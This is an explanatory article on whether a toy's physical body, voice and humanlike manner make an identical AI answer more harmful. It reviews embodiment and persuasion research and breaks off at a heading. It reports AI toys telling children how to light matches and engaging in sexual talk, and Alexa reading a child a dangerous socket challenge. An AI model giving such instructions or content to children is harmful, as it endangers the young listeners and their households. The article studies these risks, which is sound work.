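# Does a trusted physical form change how harmful an identical AI output is?

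## What makes one AI answer more harmful than another?

An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The same models run in phone apps, on laptops and in household robots, so one person can read a sentence on a screen while another hears the same sentence from a stuffed animal. How much the stuffed animal adds to the harm depends mostly on the people listening, which matters for how governments should treat toys and apps.

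In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought and tested four such toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) prints the answer Kumma gave when testers asked how to light a match. The answer addressed the listener as "little buddy" and opened with a caution: "Matches are for grown-ups to use carefully." It then gave four numbered steps, from holding the box to blowing out the flame ("Puff, like a birthday candle"), and ended with a warning never to play with matches alone and an offer to talk about fireflies.

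If an AI explains how to light a match, an adult reading the answer on a laptop learns nothing new, but a four-year-old hearing the same words from a toy bear may be finding out for the first time that the rough strip on the box makes the fire.

Kumma came with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model, but owners could choose another through a web page, and for the match question the bear was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. This detail tends to get lost. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an official analysis of a bill on toys, quotes the match answer and names only GPT-4o. Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, keeps the two apart: the match answer came from Mistral's model and the bear's sexual talk from OpenAI's. So body and model are separable. One bear can carry several models, and one model can speak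 through many bodies, which is why it makes sense to ask what the body contributes. (FoloToy suspended sales after the tests and resumed them after a week's review. In PIRG's 2026 tests Kumma cut off inappropriate talk, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), but a stuffed panda from another company explained how to light a match.)

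### What "identical output" holds fixed

A manufacturer turns a language model into a talking toy by adding a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. In the Kumma bear, one small box holds these parts and the battery. Usually, speech-recognition software turns the child's recorded speech into text, the model on a remote server generates a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly.

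Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, also sent a child's recorded voice to a server, but the software there could only pick the most relevant of several thousand lines that writers had scripted. A language model composes a new reply to any question, so it is quite possible that nobody at FoloToy had seen the bear's answer about matches before the bear gave it.

The words can change at any point along this path. Murray and colleagues found that Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game and replied with facts about the game. Most models also include some randomness, and the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question. A manufacturer can also instruct the model to play a character, which is presumably where "little buddy" comes from.

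"Identical output" has to mean exactly the same words, though the voice, body, listener and place can vary. An experimenter has to script or record the reply, because putting the same question to two devices will not ensure the same wording. In *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that generative AI can behave unpredictably "once embedded into consumer products", but that is a different problem because the words themselves change.

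### From words to injury

An answer about matches burns nobody by itself. Somebody has to hear and understand it, believe it and act on it, and nobody must step in before the injury happens. Each step depends on the ones before, so the probabilities multiply, and the expected harm of one answer is a sum over everyone it might reach:

Expected harm = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ) × P(Bᵢ | Uᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | Uᵢ, Bᵢ) × P(Nᵢ | Uᵢ, Bᵢ, Aᵢ) × Sᵢ

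The letter *i* runs over the listeners, and the vertical bar reads "given that".

- **U, understanding:** P(U) is the chance that the listener hears the answer and understands it. It is close to zero for a toddler in front of a paragraph of text, and a good deal higher once a voice reads the paragraph out.
- **B, belief:** P(B | U) is the chance that someone who has understood the answer takes it to be true.
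- **A, action:** the third factor is the chance that a listener who believes the answer does what it describes. For matches this also takes a box within reach.
- **N, no intervention:** the fourth is the chance that no parent, teacher or older sibling stops them in time.
- **S, severity:** S is how bad the outcome is, on average, once all of this has happened. It has to include harm to other people, since a child who strikes a match in bed endangers the whole household.

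Product-safety officials assess products such as ladders and drain cleaner in much the same way. Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), an assessor writes a scenario that leads step by step from the hazard to the consumer's injury. The assessor grades the injury on four levels, from injuries that normally heal completely to death or more than roughly 10% permanent disability, and then combines that grade with the scenario's probability. According to the guidelines, the possibility of falling is built into a ladder, yet many people climb one without getting hurt. The UK government's *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024) revises this method for British authorities. Assessors first determine who could be harmed, then how badly and how probably, and they count psychological as well as physical harm.

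The formula differs from the European method in one respect, which is that it sums over people. The European Commission tells assessors to report the highest single risk they find and not to add scenarios together, because anyone could easily think up hundreds of them and the total would keep growing. That objection does not apply to a sum over people, because the number of four-year-olds who own the bear does not depend on what an assessor can imagine.

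The formula leaves out some harms. People sometimes do what a machine tells them without believing it, and a child may strike a match as a game, with no opinion on whether the bear was right. A sexual or frightening answer can upset a child who does nothing afterwards. Teresa Murray of PIRG warned in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that toys may also collect children's voices, names and dates of birth, and a leaked recording does harm whatever the child thought of the answer. The formula also counts injuries that would have happened anyway, for example because the child would have learned about matches from an older brother. Measuring the harm the answer added means subtracting those injuries.

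### Form, audience and setting

The case of the adult with the laptop differs from that of the child with the bear in the listener and probably the room, as well as the device.

The form effect is the difference in outcome when the same person hears the same words in the same setting from a different kind of device. Suppose researchers randomly assigned four-year-olds to hear the same recording of the match answer in their bedrooms, half from the bear and half from a laptop. If more of the bear group went looking for matches, the difference between the groups would be the form effect. The laptop would have to play the answer aloud because four-year-olds generally can't read. No ethics board would approve this experiment, so researchers have to test harmless requests instead.

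The audience effect arises because a device reaches different people. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet companies build toys on such models and market them for children aged 3 to 12. Age labels do not help much. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, found cuddly, colourful toys labelled 13+ whose advertising shows children aged 3 to 8. In November 2026 a coalition of child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Daily Voice reports that many of the listings promoted the toy for children as young as 3 while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. A younger listener can raise or lower every factor in the formula. For example, a toddler may not follow the instructions at all, which would reduce the harm.

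The setting effect arises because people use a device in different surroundings. A child might ask the same bear about matches at the kitchen table while her father cooks, and later in her bedroom with the door shut. In the kitchen, someone overhears the question and takes over. The bear's words are no safer in the kitchen, but the fourth factor is much smaller.

Write H for expected harm, with the device, the listener and the place in brackets. The whole difference between the two cases then splits into three parts:

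H(bear, child, bedroom) − H(laptop, adult, office)

= [H(bear, child, bedroom) − H(laptop, child, bedroom)], the form effect

\+ [H(laptop, child, bedroom) − H(laptop, adult, bedroom)], the audience effect

\+ [H(laptop, adult, bedroom) − H(laptop, adult, office)], the setting effect

The middle terms cancel, so the sum is exact, but the split is not unique. Here the first line measures the form effect on a child. If the devices had been swapped while the adult was still listening, the figure might have been different, because a bear could sway a child but not an adult. An experiment with university students and a robot may therefore give a valid form effect for students but provide little evidence about toddlers.

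Products on the market change all of these at once, which is probably the main reason public debate doesn't separate them. The author's statement for California's SB 867 describes the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who took his own life after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot, and continues, "Now, this same technology is being put into toys." Setzer used a phone app, so his death is evidence about what can happen to a teenager without a toy or robot. It is relevant to teddy bears only on the further assumption that smaller children are more vulnerable still. That may well be right, but it concerns the audience and would apply equally to a tablet. Two US senators argued the same way in a letter to toy makers, which Senator Blackburn's office published in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025). They moved from chatbots that had encouraged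 self-harm to toys for "the youngest children who have the least ability to recognize this danger", and then to Kumma and the matches.

Children Now, which sponsors the Californian bill, wrote to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the potential for harm rises significantly in toys "specifically marketed as companions for younger children". That phrase combines a physical body, a relationship and an age group, so a reader cannot tell which of them raises the potential for harm. The state's paediatricians compared chatbot toys with traditional ones. This comparison is reasonable for a parent choosing a toy, but it shows the effect of adding a chatbot to a toy. Isolating the effect of physical form requires comparing the same chatbot with and without a toy's body.

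How much of the extra harm comes from a toy's physical form, rather than the age of its audience, matters for policy. If age accounts for nearly all of it, an effective age limit on every device would achieve about as much as a special rule for toys. If the physical form also adds harm, the same child would be safer with an app than with a toy bear that gives the same answers.

### Bodies and trust

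Researchers use four terms in the explanations they test for why a body might affect how harmful an answer is. Embodiment means having a physical body, such as a robot or a toy, through which an AI system addresses people. Physical presence means that this body is in the same room as the listener, so a robot on a video call is embodied but not physically present. Social presence is the listener's sense of being with another social being, which even a voice on the telephone can produce. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human, as when a child worries that a toy bear will be lonely at night.

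Trust is the listener's willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it. Overtrust is relying on a source more than its reliability warrants. The suspicion about AI toys is that soft fur and a friendly voice raise trust without changing trustworthiness, because the same model supplies the words.

The match answer suggests that the result could be less simple than that. Its steps were accurate, so a child would not be wrong to believe them. Overtrust would begin if she took the bear's readiness to explain as permission to try. But the answer also warned that matches are for grown-ups, and a child who trusts the bear more than a laptop may take that warning more seriously. The bear could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which part of the answer influences her more. If nearly all four-year-olds already believe a plain loudspeaker, a bear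 can hardly increase belief at that age, though it might still change what they do.

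## Do people trust or obey a physical robot more than a screen?

Adults sometimes comply more with a robot in the room than with the same robot on a screen, at least when it makes an odd request. It's much less clear whether they also trust it more. Two reviews that tallied the results of several dozen experiments favoured the physical robot, but two newer ones that averaged the results found no significant difference. Hardly any of these experiments included plain text, so they can't establish how a talking bear compares with a chatbot on a laptop.

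### The standard experiment

Researchers script a robot's words, voice and gestures, then vary how people meet it. One group sits in a room with the robot, a second sees it over a live video link, and a third sees an animated character on a screen, usually drawn to resemble the robot. The researchers record what people do, such as whether they carry out a request, and ask them afterwards how intelligent, likeable or trustworthy they found the robot or character.

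Comparing the room with the video isolates physical presence, because the body and the behaviour stay the same and only the location changes. Comparing the video with the animation isolates embodiment: both appear on a screen, but only one of them shows a real body. Many experiments leave out the video and compare the robot in the room directly with the animation, which changes both things at once:

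robot in room − animation = (robot in room − robot on video) + (robot on video − animation)

The first bracket is the effect of presence and the second is that of embodiment. A parent choosing between a toy bear and a tablet app with a cartoon bear needs only the total on the left-hand side, because no company sells a video link to a physical bear. Splitting the total helps explain why a difference arises.

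It is hard to isolate the effect of a robot's physical presence by comparing it with the same robot on a screen. A flat screen usually makes the robot look smaller and its pointing harder to follow, so someone may fail to carry out a request only because she can't tell which object the robot is pointing at.

### Books in the bin

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) covers a 2011 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues in which 59 adults in the United States helped a humanoid robot called Nico move books. Some had Nico in the room, some saw it on live video, and others saw the video with three-dimensional information added to make the robot's gestures clearer. Most of Nico's requests were ordinary, such as moving a stack of books from one shelf to another, but it also asked people to put a stack of books in the bin.

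People readily greeted the robot and helped with the ordinary tasks, whether it was in the room or on video. But more people threw the books in the bin when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. The clearer gestures did not remove this difference, so misunderstanding is probably not the reason for it. People also kept further away from the physical robot and rated it more positively in the questionnaire.

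If nearly everyone agrees to move books between shelves, the robot's presence can hardly increase compliance. Its presence can only matter when people hesitate. People tend to hesitate over dangerous requests as well as silly ones, so the bin result is more relevant to harm than the shelf result.

The researchers treated the bin request as a test of trust, but participants may have complied for other reasons. They may have found it awkward to refuse someone a metre away, or assumed that the experimenters didn't mind losing the books. In terms of the harm formula, the experiment provides evidence about action but little about belief.

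A later pair of experiments tested compliance differently and found a much smaller effect of physical presence. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants searched for targets in images and got ambiguous feedback on their performance. When they asked to stop, a coach urged them several times to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot called Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was either in the room or on live video. People kept practising for a robot for up to 11 minutes, though they complied less than they did with a human coach. The coach's physical presence had only a weak effect. The second experiment added a larger robot, Baxter, and recruited people from a culture with a strict chain of command, and its findings were the same.

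Both projects measured behaviour and used live video, so neither choice explains the difference. However, the projects made different requests, and one of these, to carry on with a dull task, was tiresome but not strange.

### Counting the results

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and recorded the direction of each result. Robots in the room were more persuasive and were viewed more positively than robots on a screen, whether shown on video or as an animated version. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video.

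Li then compared robots on video with animated characters, found that people responded to them in much the same way, and concluded that presence, rather than having a body, explains how people respond to social robots. This conclusion relies on not finding a difference, which is weak evidence if the experiments were small. It also conflicts with an early result in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004). The first experiment in that paper compared a robot, an animated character and a human, with 32 participants. In the second, people reacted similarly to the robot even when it was not in the room, which suggests that a real body might matter even at a distance.

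Deng and colleagues counted results from a larger set of 65 experiments published between 2003 and 2017. They looked at how well people did the task, including whether they did what the robot asked, and how people perceived the robot.

| Result for the physical robot | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solely positive | 41 | 63.1% |
| Mixed, leaning positive | 10 | 15.4% |
| Neutral | 10 | 15.4% |
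| Mixed, leaning negative | 1 | 1.5% |
| Solely negative | 3 | 4.6% |

On task performance alone, 37 experiments favoured the physical robot, 12 found no difference and 3 favoured the alternative. Such a lopsided result would be very unlikely to arise by chance if every experiment were equally likely to be published.

Still, a count of this kind gives no idea of how large the difference is. An experiment in which a robot raises compliance by two percentage points adds as much to the total as one in which it raises compliance by fifty. Nor does the count allow for sample size. One experiment with three elderly adults and another with 178 adults each add one to the "solely positive" row. The book experiment adds three, because Deng and colleagues list it as three experiments with 59 participants each. (Counting it once would lower the share only slightly, to about 62%.)

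In the tables of Deng and colleagues, 15 of the 24 experiments with fewer than 30 participants came out solely positive (62.5%), as did 26 of the 41 larger ones (63.4%). This similarity is a problem because, if the physical robot really has a modest advantage, larger experiments should report a significant one noticeably more often. For example, if the correlation between the type of device and the outcome is 0.2, an experiment that splits 30 people between two groups would detect it about 18% of the time, and one with 100 people about half the time.

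One possible reason is that researchers who ran small experiments and found nothing never published them. Another is that many small experiments show every participant both devices, so they need fewer people to detect a difference. The tables don't show which explanation is right, but the first would inflate the count. Deng and colleagues warn that many of the experiments were too small to give dependable findings.

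### Averaging the results

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems. It converts each experiment's result into an effect size, a standardised measure of how large the difference is. It then averages the effect sizes, giving larger experiments more weight. The two newer reviews use a correlation, *r*, where zero means the type of device made no difference.

Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, included only experiments that compared a robot in the room with a virtual or video version of much the same robot. They searched four databases and took another 58 candidates from earlier reviews, so they drew partly on the same literature as the two counts. They did not pool trust or compliance, because they analysed only three of their 16 groups of outcomes: anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement (roughly, how much people want to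 keep interacting with the robot).

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Participants | Average *r* | 95% interval | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 | 75% |

The figures seem to give the effect of replacing the physical robot with an image, so a minus sign would mean the image scored lower. None of the three differences is statistically significant, because all three intervals include zero. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that images are a viable substitute for physical robots in research.

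That is more than the data support, except perhaps for anthropomorphism. For social presence, an interval from −0.41 to 0.16 is compatible with no effect, but also with quite a large loss when the robot is shown on a screen instead. Showing equivalence requires ruling out differences big enough to matter, and nine studies with 376 people in total don't provide enough data to do that.

The last column of the table, I², is at least as important as the averages. It estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, and 79% means that most of it does. For social presence, the individual results have a standard deviation of about 0.35, nearly three times the average, so a physical body may well have helped in some experiments and made things worse in others. This makes the near-zero average a poor guide to any particular robot, and especially to a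 toy.

The other meta-analysis, a 2025 preprint titled *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, does include trust. It covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants and tests whether people accept a robot more readily when it is in the room. Across 25 of the studies, the average *r* was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. The preprint also found no significant difference in trust, social presence, attitude, enjoyment, anxiety, intention to use the robot or actual use. Effect sizes for the separate measures ranged from −0.13 to 0.16.

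This interval is much narrower, and it makes a large average effect on acceptance unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one. A correlation of 0.07 would result if 54 of 100 people followed one device's instructions and 47 of 100 followed the other's. At 0.16, the figures would be 58 and 42. A gap of that size would be hard to notice in a laboratory, but it could matter for a dangerous answer that reached a great many homes.

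### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the conflict arises because the reviews measured different things. Li's finding on persuasion and the bin result concern what people do, while the two meta-analyses mostly concern what people think of the robot. Someone can rate a robot and its on-screen image equally trustworthy and still find the robot harder to refuse.

In individual experiments, a physical body sometimes improved task performance but worsened people's perceptions, or did the reverse. In two experiments listed by Deng and colleagues, with 179 and 457 adults, Ju and Sirkin compared an information kiosk that had a mechanical arm with one whose arm was projected or drawn on a screen. The mechanical arm did better on task performance, but people perceived it less favourably. Powers and colleagues found the reverse with 113 adults, who perceived a robot called Nursebot more favourably than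 a projected character but did worse at the task with the robot.

An earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues fits this account. According to Esterwood and colleagues, it found an advantage for physical robots on objective measures, such as observed behaviour, but not in questionnaires. Esterwood and colleagues' own preprint found no significant effect on engagement with either kind of measure, and the kind of measure did not explain why results varied across its studies. For objective measures of engagement, its interval ran from −0.61 to 0.26, based on only five studies. The difference between questionnaires and behaviour is still a good candidate explanation, but nobody has confirmed it, and the weak effect on persistence in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* counts against it.

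The kind of image may also matter. Both meta-analyses combine ordinary screens with virtual reality, in which a headset can make a life-size robot appear to stand in front of the viewer. For social presence, Esterwood and colleagues found an average of −0.25 for screens and almost exactly zero for virtual reality. The screen figure is twice the combined one, and its interval, from −0.57 to 0.04, only just includes zero. The results overlap too much to establish a difference between screens and virtual reality. But the screen figure is more relevant to comparing toys with phones or tablets, and it leans towards the physical robot.

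Screen-based experiments can also mislead researchers, even when average ratings are similar for robots on screen and in person. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) tested whether people attribute more of a mind to a robot when it is described as having one, or when it behaves sociably. The description had this effect in an online experiment that used a picture of the robot, and the behaviour had it in one that used a video. Neither had the same influence with a real robot. Online experiments are cheap and now common, but some of their findings may not hold for a physical robot in someone's home.

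Novelty is another plausible but less tested explanation. Most of the experiments were short, and many participants had presumably never met a robot before. Deng and colleagues argue that a robot's body shapes first impressions, which matter less once people have seen what the robot can do. If so, a single session would overstate the effect of a toy that a child has owned for months, unless the child's attachment to it grows over that time. Neither meta-analysis reports a comparison of short and long use.

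The type of task probably also matters. Deng and colleagues suggest that a system without a body is good enough for giving information or asking people to reveal personal details, and that a body helps when the purpose is a relationship, as with a companion in the home. An AI toy does all of these. The preprint tested whether the robot's field of work or the human's role explained the variation, and neither did. But those categories are too broad to separate a request to move books from a request to throw them away, which was the distinction that mattered in the book experiment.

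None of the four reviews deals mainly with children. Of the 65 experiments in Deng and colleagues, 16 included children, and the average participant in Esterwood and colleagues was about 30 years old. Soft toys are even rarer, with Deng and colleagues classing only one robot as a bear, the Robotphone from Keio University in Japan. In the experiment that used it, 16 adults did equally well with the bear and an on-screen version.

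### Almost no plain text

Nearly all of these experiments compare a robot with a picture of a robot. The picture generally has a face and often speaks and gestures. That comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding whether a project needs an expensive machine, but it doesn't cover reading a chatbot's text, which is how many people use one.

Deng and colleagues list what each physical robot was compared with. Their 65 rows include one comparison with a voice alone and none with text alone, although they mention elsewhere that one of the research teams, Looije and colleagues, had used a text interface. In the voice experiment, 76 adults in the Netherlands ran a simulated washing machine and tried to save electricity while either a cat-like robot called iCat or a computer commented on their energy use. The robot did better than the computer on both task performance and perception. However,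 the robot had a face as well as a body and the computer had neither, so the result does not isolate the effect of the body.

The full difference between a talking robot and text on a screen has at least three parts:

robot − text = (robot − animated character) + (animated character − voice alone) + (voice alone − text)

The reviews cover the first bracket, the difference between a physical body and a screen, but barely address the other two. Even if that difference were zero, a child might still respond very differently to a toy bear than to a paragraph of text because of the bear's voice and manner. A talking cartoon bear on a tablet would, in that case, have the same influence as the toy, and a law that covered only the toy would miss it.

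## What do a voice and a humanlike manner add to the same words?

Experiments show fairly clearly that a natural voice makes people more likely to think a human mind produced the words. There is much weaker evidence that it also makes them believe the words more. A humanlike manner can make people believe the words less when they suspect that a machine is trying to sell them something.

### Why people treat machines as people

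In the 1990s, Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers and televisions much as they respond to each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) summarises their explanation, which is that the human brain has not evolved to tell a simulated person from a real one. In one experiment, Nass and colleagues compared a television labelled a specialist, which showed only news or only entertainment, with one labelled a generalist, which showed both. The programmes were the same, but people liked the specialist set more and rated it as more informative.

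If this account is right, even plain text should get some social response, and a voice should strengthen it in nearly everyone. Matthew Lombard and Kun Xu later ranked the cues, treating a human voice or a human shape as enough on its own to make people respond socially, but not text or machine-sounding speech. On that view, the social response should increase most when people hear a reply in a natural voice instead of reading it, and putting the voice in a body might add little.

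In *On Seeing Human*, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) explain anthropomorphism more by the person's knowledge and motives than by the machine's features. People know more about human minds than about any other kind, so they fall back on that knowledge when something looks or behaves like a human (elicited agent knowledge). They do so more readily when they badly want to understand or predict what the thing will do (effectance motivation) and when they lack company (sociality motivation). The psychologist Juliana Schroeder likewise argues that such motives can lead people to anthropomorphize intuitively.

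This theory predicts that the same talking bear will seem more human to a lonely owner than to one with friends in the room, and more human to someone who has no idea how it works than to someone who understands it. If so, the effect of adding a voice would vary from person to person, and no single figure could describe it.

Neither theory implies that people believe whatever they treat as human. People know that liars and car dealers have minds too.

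### The same script, read and heard

Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, presented the same scripts as text or as speech and asked people whether a human or a computer had created them. In four experiments, people were more likely to infer a human author when they heard a script than when they read it, even if a computer had written it. People who watched a subtitled video of someone performing the script, without hearing the voice, were no more likely to infer a human author than people who only read it.

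The voice also had to sound natural. When the researchers removed the changes in pace and intonation, the difference between speech and text disappeared. Many devices of that time spoke rather flatly, while current models vary their pace and pitch, so older experiments with synthetic speech may understate the effect of today's voices.

Guessing who wrote a script is different from believing it. Schroeder and her colleagues also studied human speakers, and found that people judged someone with a controversial opinion as more thoughtful when they heard the opinion than when they read it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, Schroeder mentions only "preliminary evidence" on persuasion, from one study.

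A much older study suggests why the effect on belief might be inconsistent. In *Communication Modality as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly (1983) gave students the same message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape, from either a likeable or an unpleasant speaker. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on tape, and the unpleasant one was more persuasive in writing. A voice seems to make the speaker more noticeable, which helps only if the listener likes the speaker. Companies design toys to be likeable, so this result is a reason to expect a toy's voice to increase belief, although the speakers in the experiment were people.

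There is little direct evidence for machines. Xu and colleagues collected experiments on robots, chatbots and voice assistants from papers available by May 2020. Eight comparisons measured how a voice affects trust, but six compared one voice with another, such as a human recording with a synthetic voice. Only two compared speech with text. The correlation between hearing a voice and trusting the machine was about 0.13 in an experiment with 198 people and a large robot called PR2, and 0.02 in one with 111 people and a smartphone assistant. Weighting the two by size gives an average of about 0.10, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.10 would mean that about 55 of 100 people trust a machine that speaks, compared with 45 of 100 for one that writes.

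Schroeder and Schroeder, in *Trusting in Machines*, tested the effect of speaking to a machine separately from the effect of hearing it speak. In their field experiment, people either talked or typed to a chatbot app, which replied in either speech or text. People who talked were more willing to share personal information, but the form of the app's reply made no difference. A toy bear has no keyboard, so its owner has to talk to it, which may increase the privacy risk even if the bear's voice doesn't make it more credible.

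### Four weeks of text or voice

A ten-minute experiment can't show how using a voice chatbot every day affects someone, so researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

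The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reported that voice initially appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In its summary of the results, OpenAI likewise linked voice to better well-being when people used it briefly and to worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day. The engaging voice did no more harm over the four weeks than the neutral voice or text.

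The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), replaces those results. Fang and colleagues now report no significant effect of text, neutral voice or engaging voice on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse in every condition.

That last finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voice at random but not the number of minutes, and lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. The earlier finding about voice and heavy use has the same problem. People who talk to a machine for a long time may differ from people who type to one for a long time, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

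Each of the three modes had about 327 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations about four times in five. The null result therefore makes a large effect of voice on the average adult's loneliness over four weeks unlikely. But the trial doesn't isolate the voice, because the instructions that gave the chatbot its voices also changed what it said. It also didn't test whether people believed or followed particular answers. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive did tend to be more dependent on it, which links trust to harm in another way.

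### OpenAI's persuasion tests

OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o, Kumma's original default model, in both text and speech before releasing its voice mode. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), rated the risk as marginally "medium" for text and "low" for voice. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the lower rating for voice may not mean that speech persuades less than text.

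For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers and measured opinions on political topics such as abortion and the minimum wage. The AI did better in three of twelve comparisons but not overall. For voice, OpenAI compared the AI with human voices, measured hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, and surveyed people again a week later.

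| What people heard | Shift in opinion at once | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip of GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Audio clip of a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The AI voice persuaded people less than a human voice did. Its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones, and its clips had 78%. Nobody in the voice test read the words, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would have persuaded people more with the same words on a screen. Most of the effect was gone after a week for both AI and human speakers. This fading matters less for an answer about matches, because a child could act on it within minutes.

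In the rest of the card, OpenAI mostly scored transcripts. It converted written test questions to speech, played them to the model and graded the text of the reply. The spoken replies were acceptable in 100% of cases and the written ones in 99%. This method can detect forbidden answers given aloud, but a soothing delivery and a menacing one get the same grade if the words match. OpenAI did restrict erotic and violent speech because such content "may be more evocative or harmful" aloud than in text, but the card gives no measurement of the difference.

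In April 2025, OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion specifically under its Preparedness Framework, its system for judging severe risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card then introduced a test for emotional reliance, which checks whether the model's replies breach OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

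The card for a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, includes tests with spoken prompts that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 with the earlier voice mode to 0.91, and the score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.63 to 0.97. Testers also probed the model for scams and manipulation, and examined how it handled voices that sounded like a child's. The tests are useful to anyone building a talking toy, but the scores measure the model's replies, not how listeners react to them.

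Text has become very persuasive even without a voice. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply quickly. Human experts who had practised against the AI could match it once the researchers limited it to human speeds and message lengths.

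If persuasion depends on how much the model says, a spoken political argument might persuade less than a written one from the same model. Most people speak at around 150 words a minute, but adults read silently at nearer 240. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, however. The slower pace of speech would hardly affect an answer about matches, which needs just a few short steps.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI shifted people's opinions more than a control conversation did, in both text and audio. But only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they saw a transcript as they listened, so the study can't establish the effect of voice alone.

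### What listeners can't check

Speech also makes an answer harder to review and check. A reader can go back over a sentence, follow a link, see which website an answer came from and compare it with the next search result, while a listener hears one answer, once, at the speaker's pace. On a screen, Kumma's four steps for lighting a match would appear together with the closing warning, but a listener who wandered off after the fourth step would miss the warning.

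In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked her family's Amazon Echo smart speaker for a challenge. She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been doing exercises from a YouTube video. Alexa, the speaker's voice assistant, replied with a challenge it had found on the web, which was to plug a phone charger about halfway into a wall socket and then "touch a penny to the exposed prongs". This can cause an electric shock or a fire. Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and her daughter said she was too smart to do it, the BBC reported. Amazon said it had acted quickly to fix the error.

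Alexa read this answer from an article instead of composing it, as a language model would. The article was about the "penny challenge", a craze that had spread on TikTok, and appears to have been a warning. Someone who opened the page would have seen that, but Alexa read out only an extract. It also named the website, but a spoken name didn't give a ten-year-old in the middle of an exercise session a link to open.

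The words did leave a record, since Livdahl posted a screenshot of them. Amazon's app keeps a history of what people ask Alexa and how it replies, but a parent has to know about the history and look at it. Whether a toy keeps one depends on the manufacturer.

The girl heard and understood the instruction but did not act on it, and her mother was there to step in. The case shows that a speaker can give a child a dangerous instruction without its original context. It doesn't show that the voice made the instruction more convincing. Children had already been watching the same stunt on video, which may well be more tempting than hearing about it.

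The loss of context could still affect what listeners believe. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory that people weigh arguments when they are willing and able to think about them, and otherwise rely on surface cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. Speech makes arguments harder to check and adds a surface cue. A friendly voice should therefore matter most when the listener is tired, distracted or too young to follow the reasoning.

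### A car called Iris

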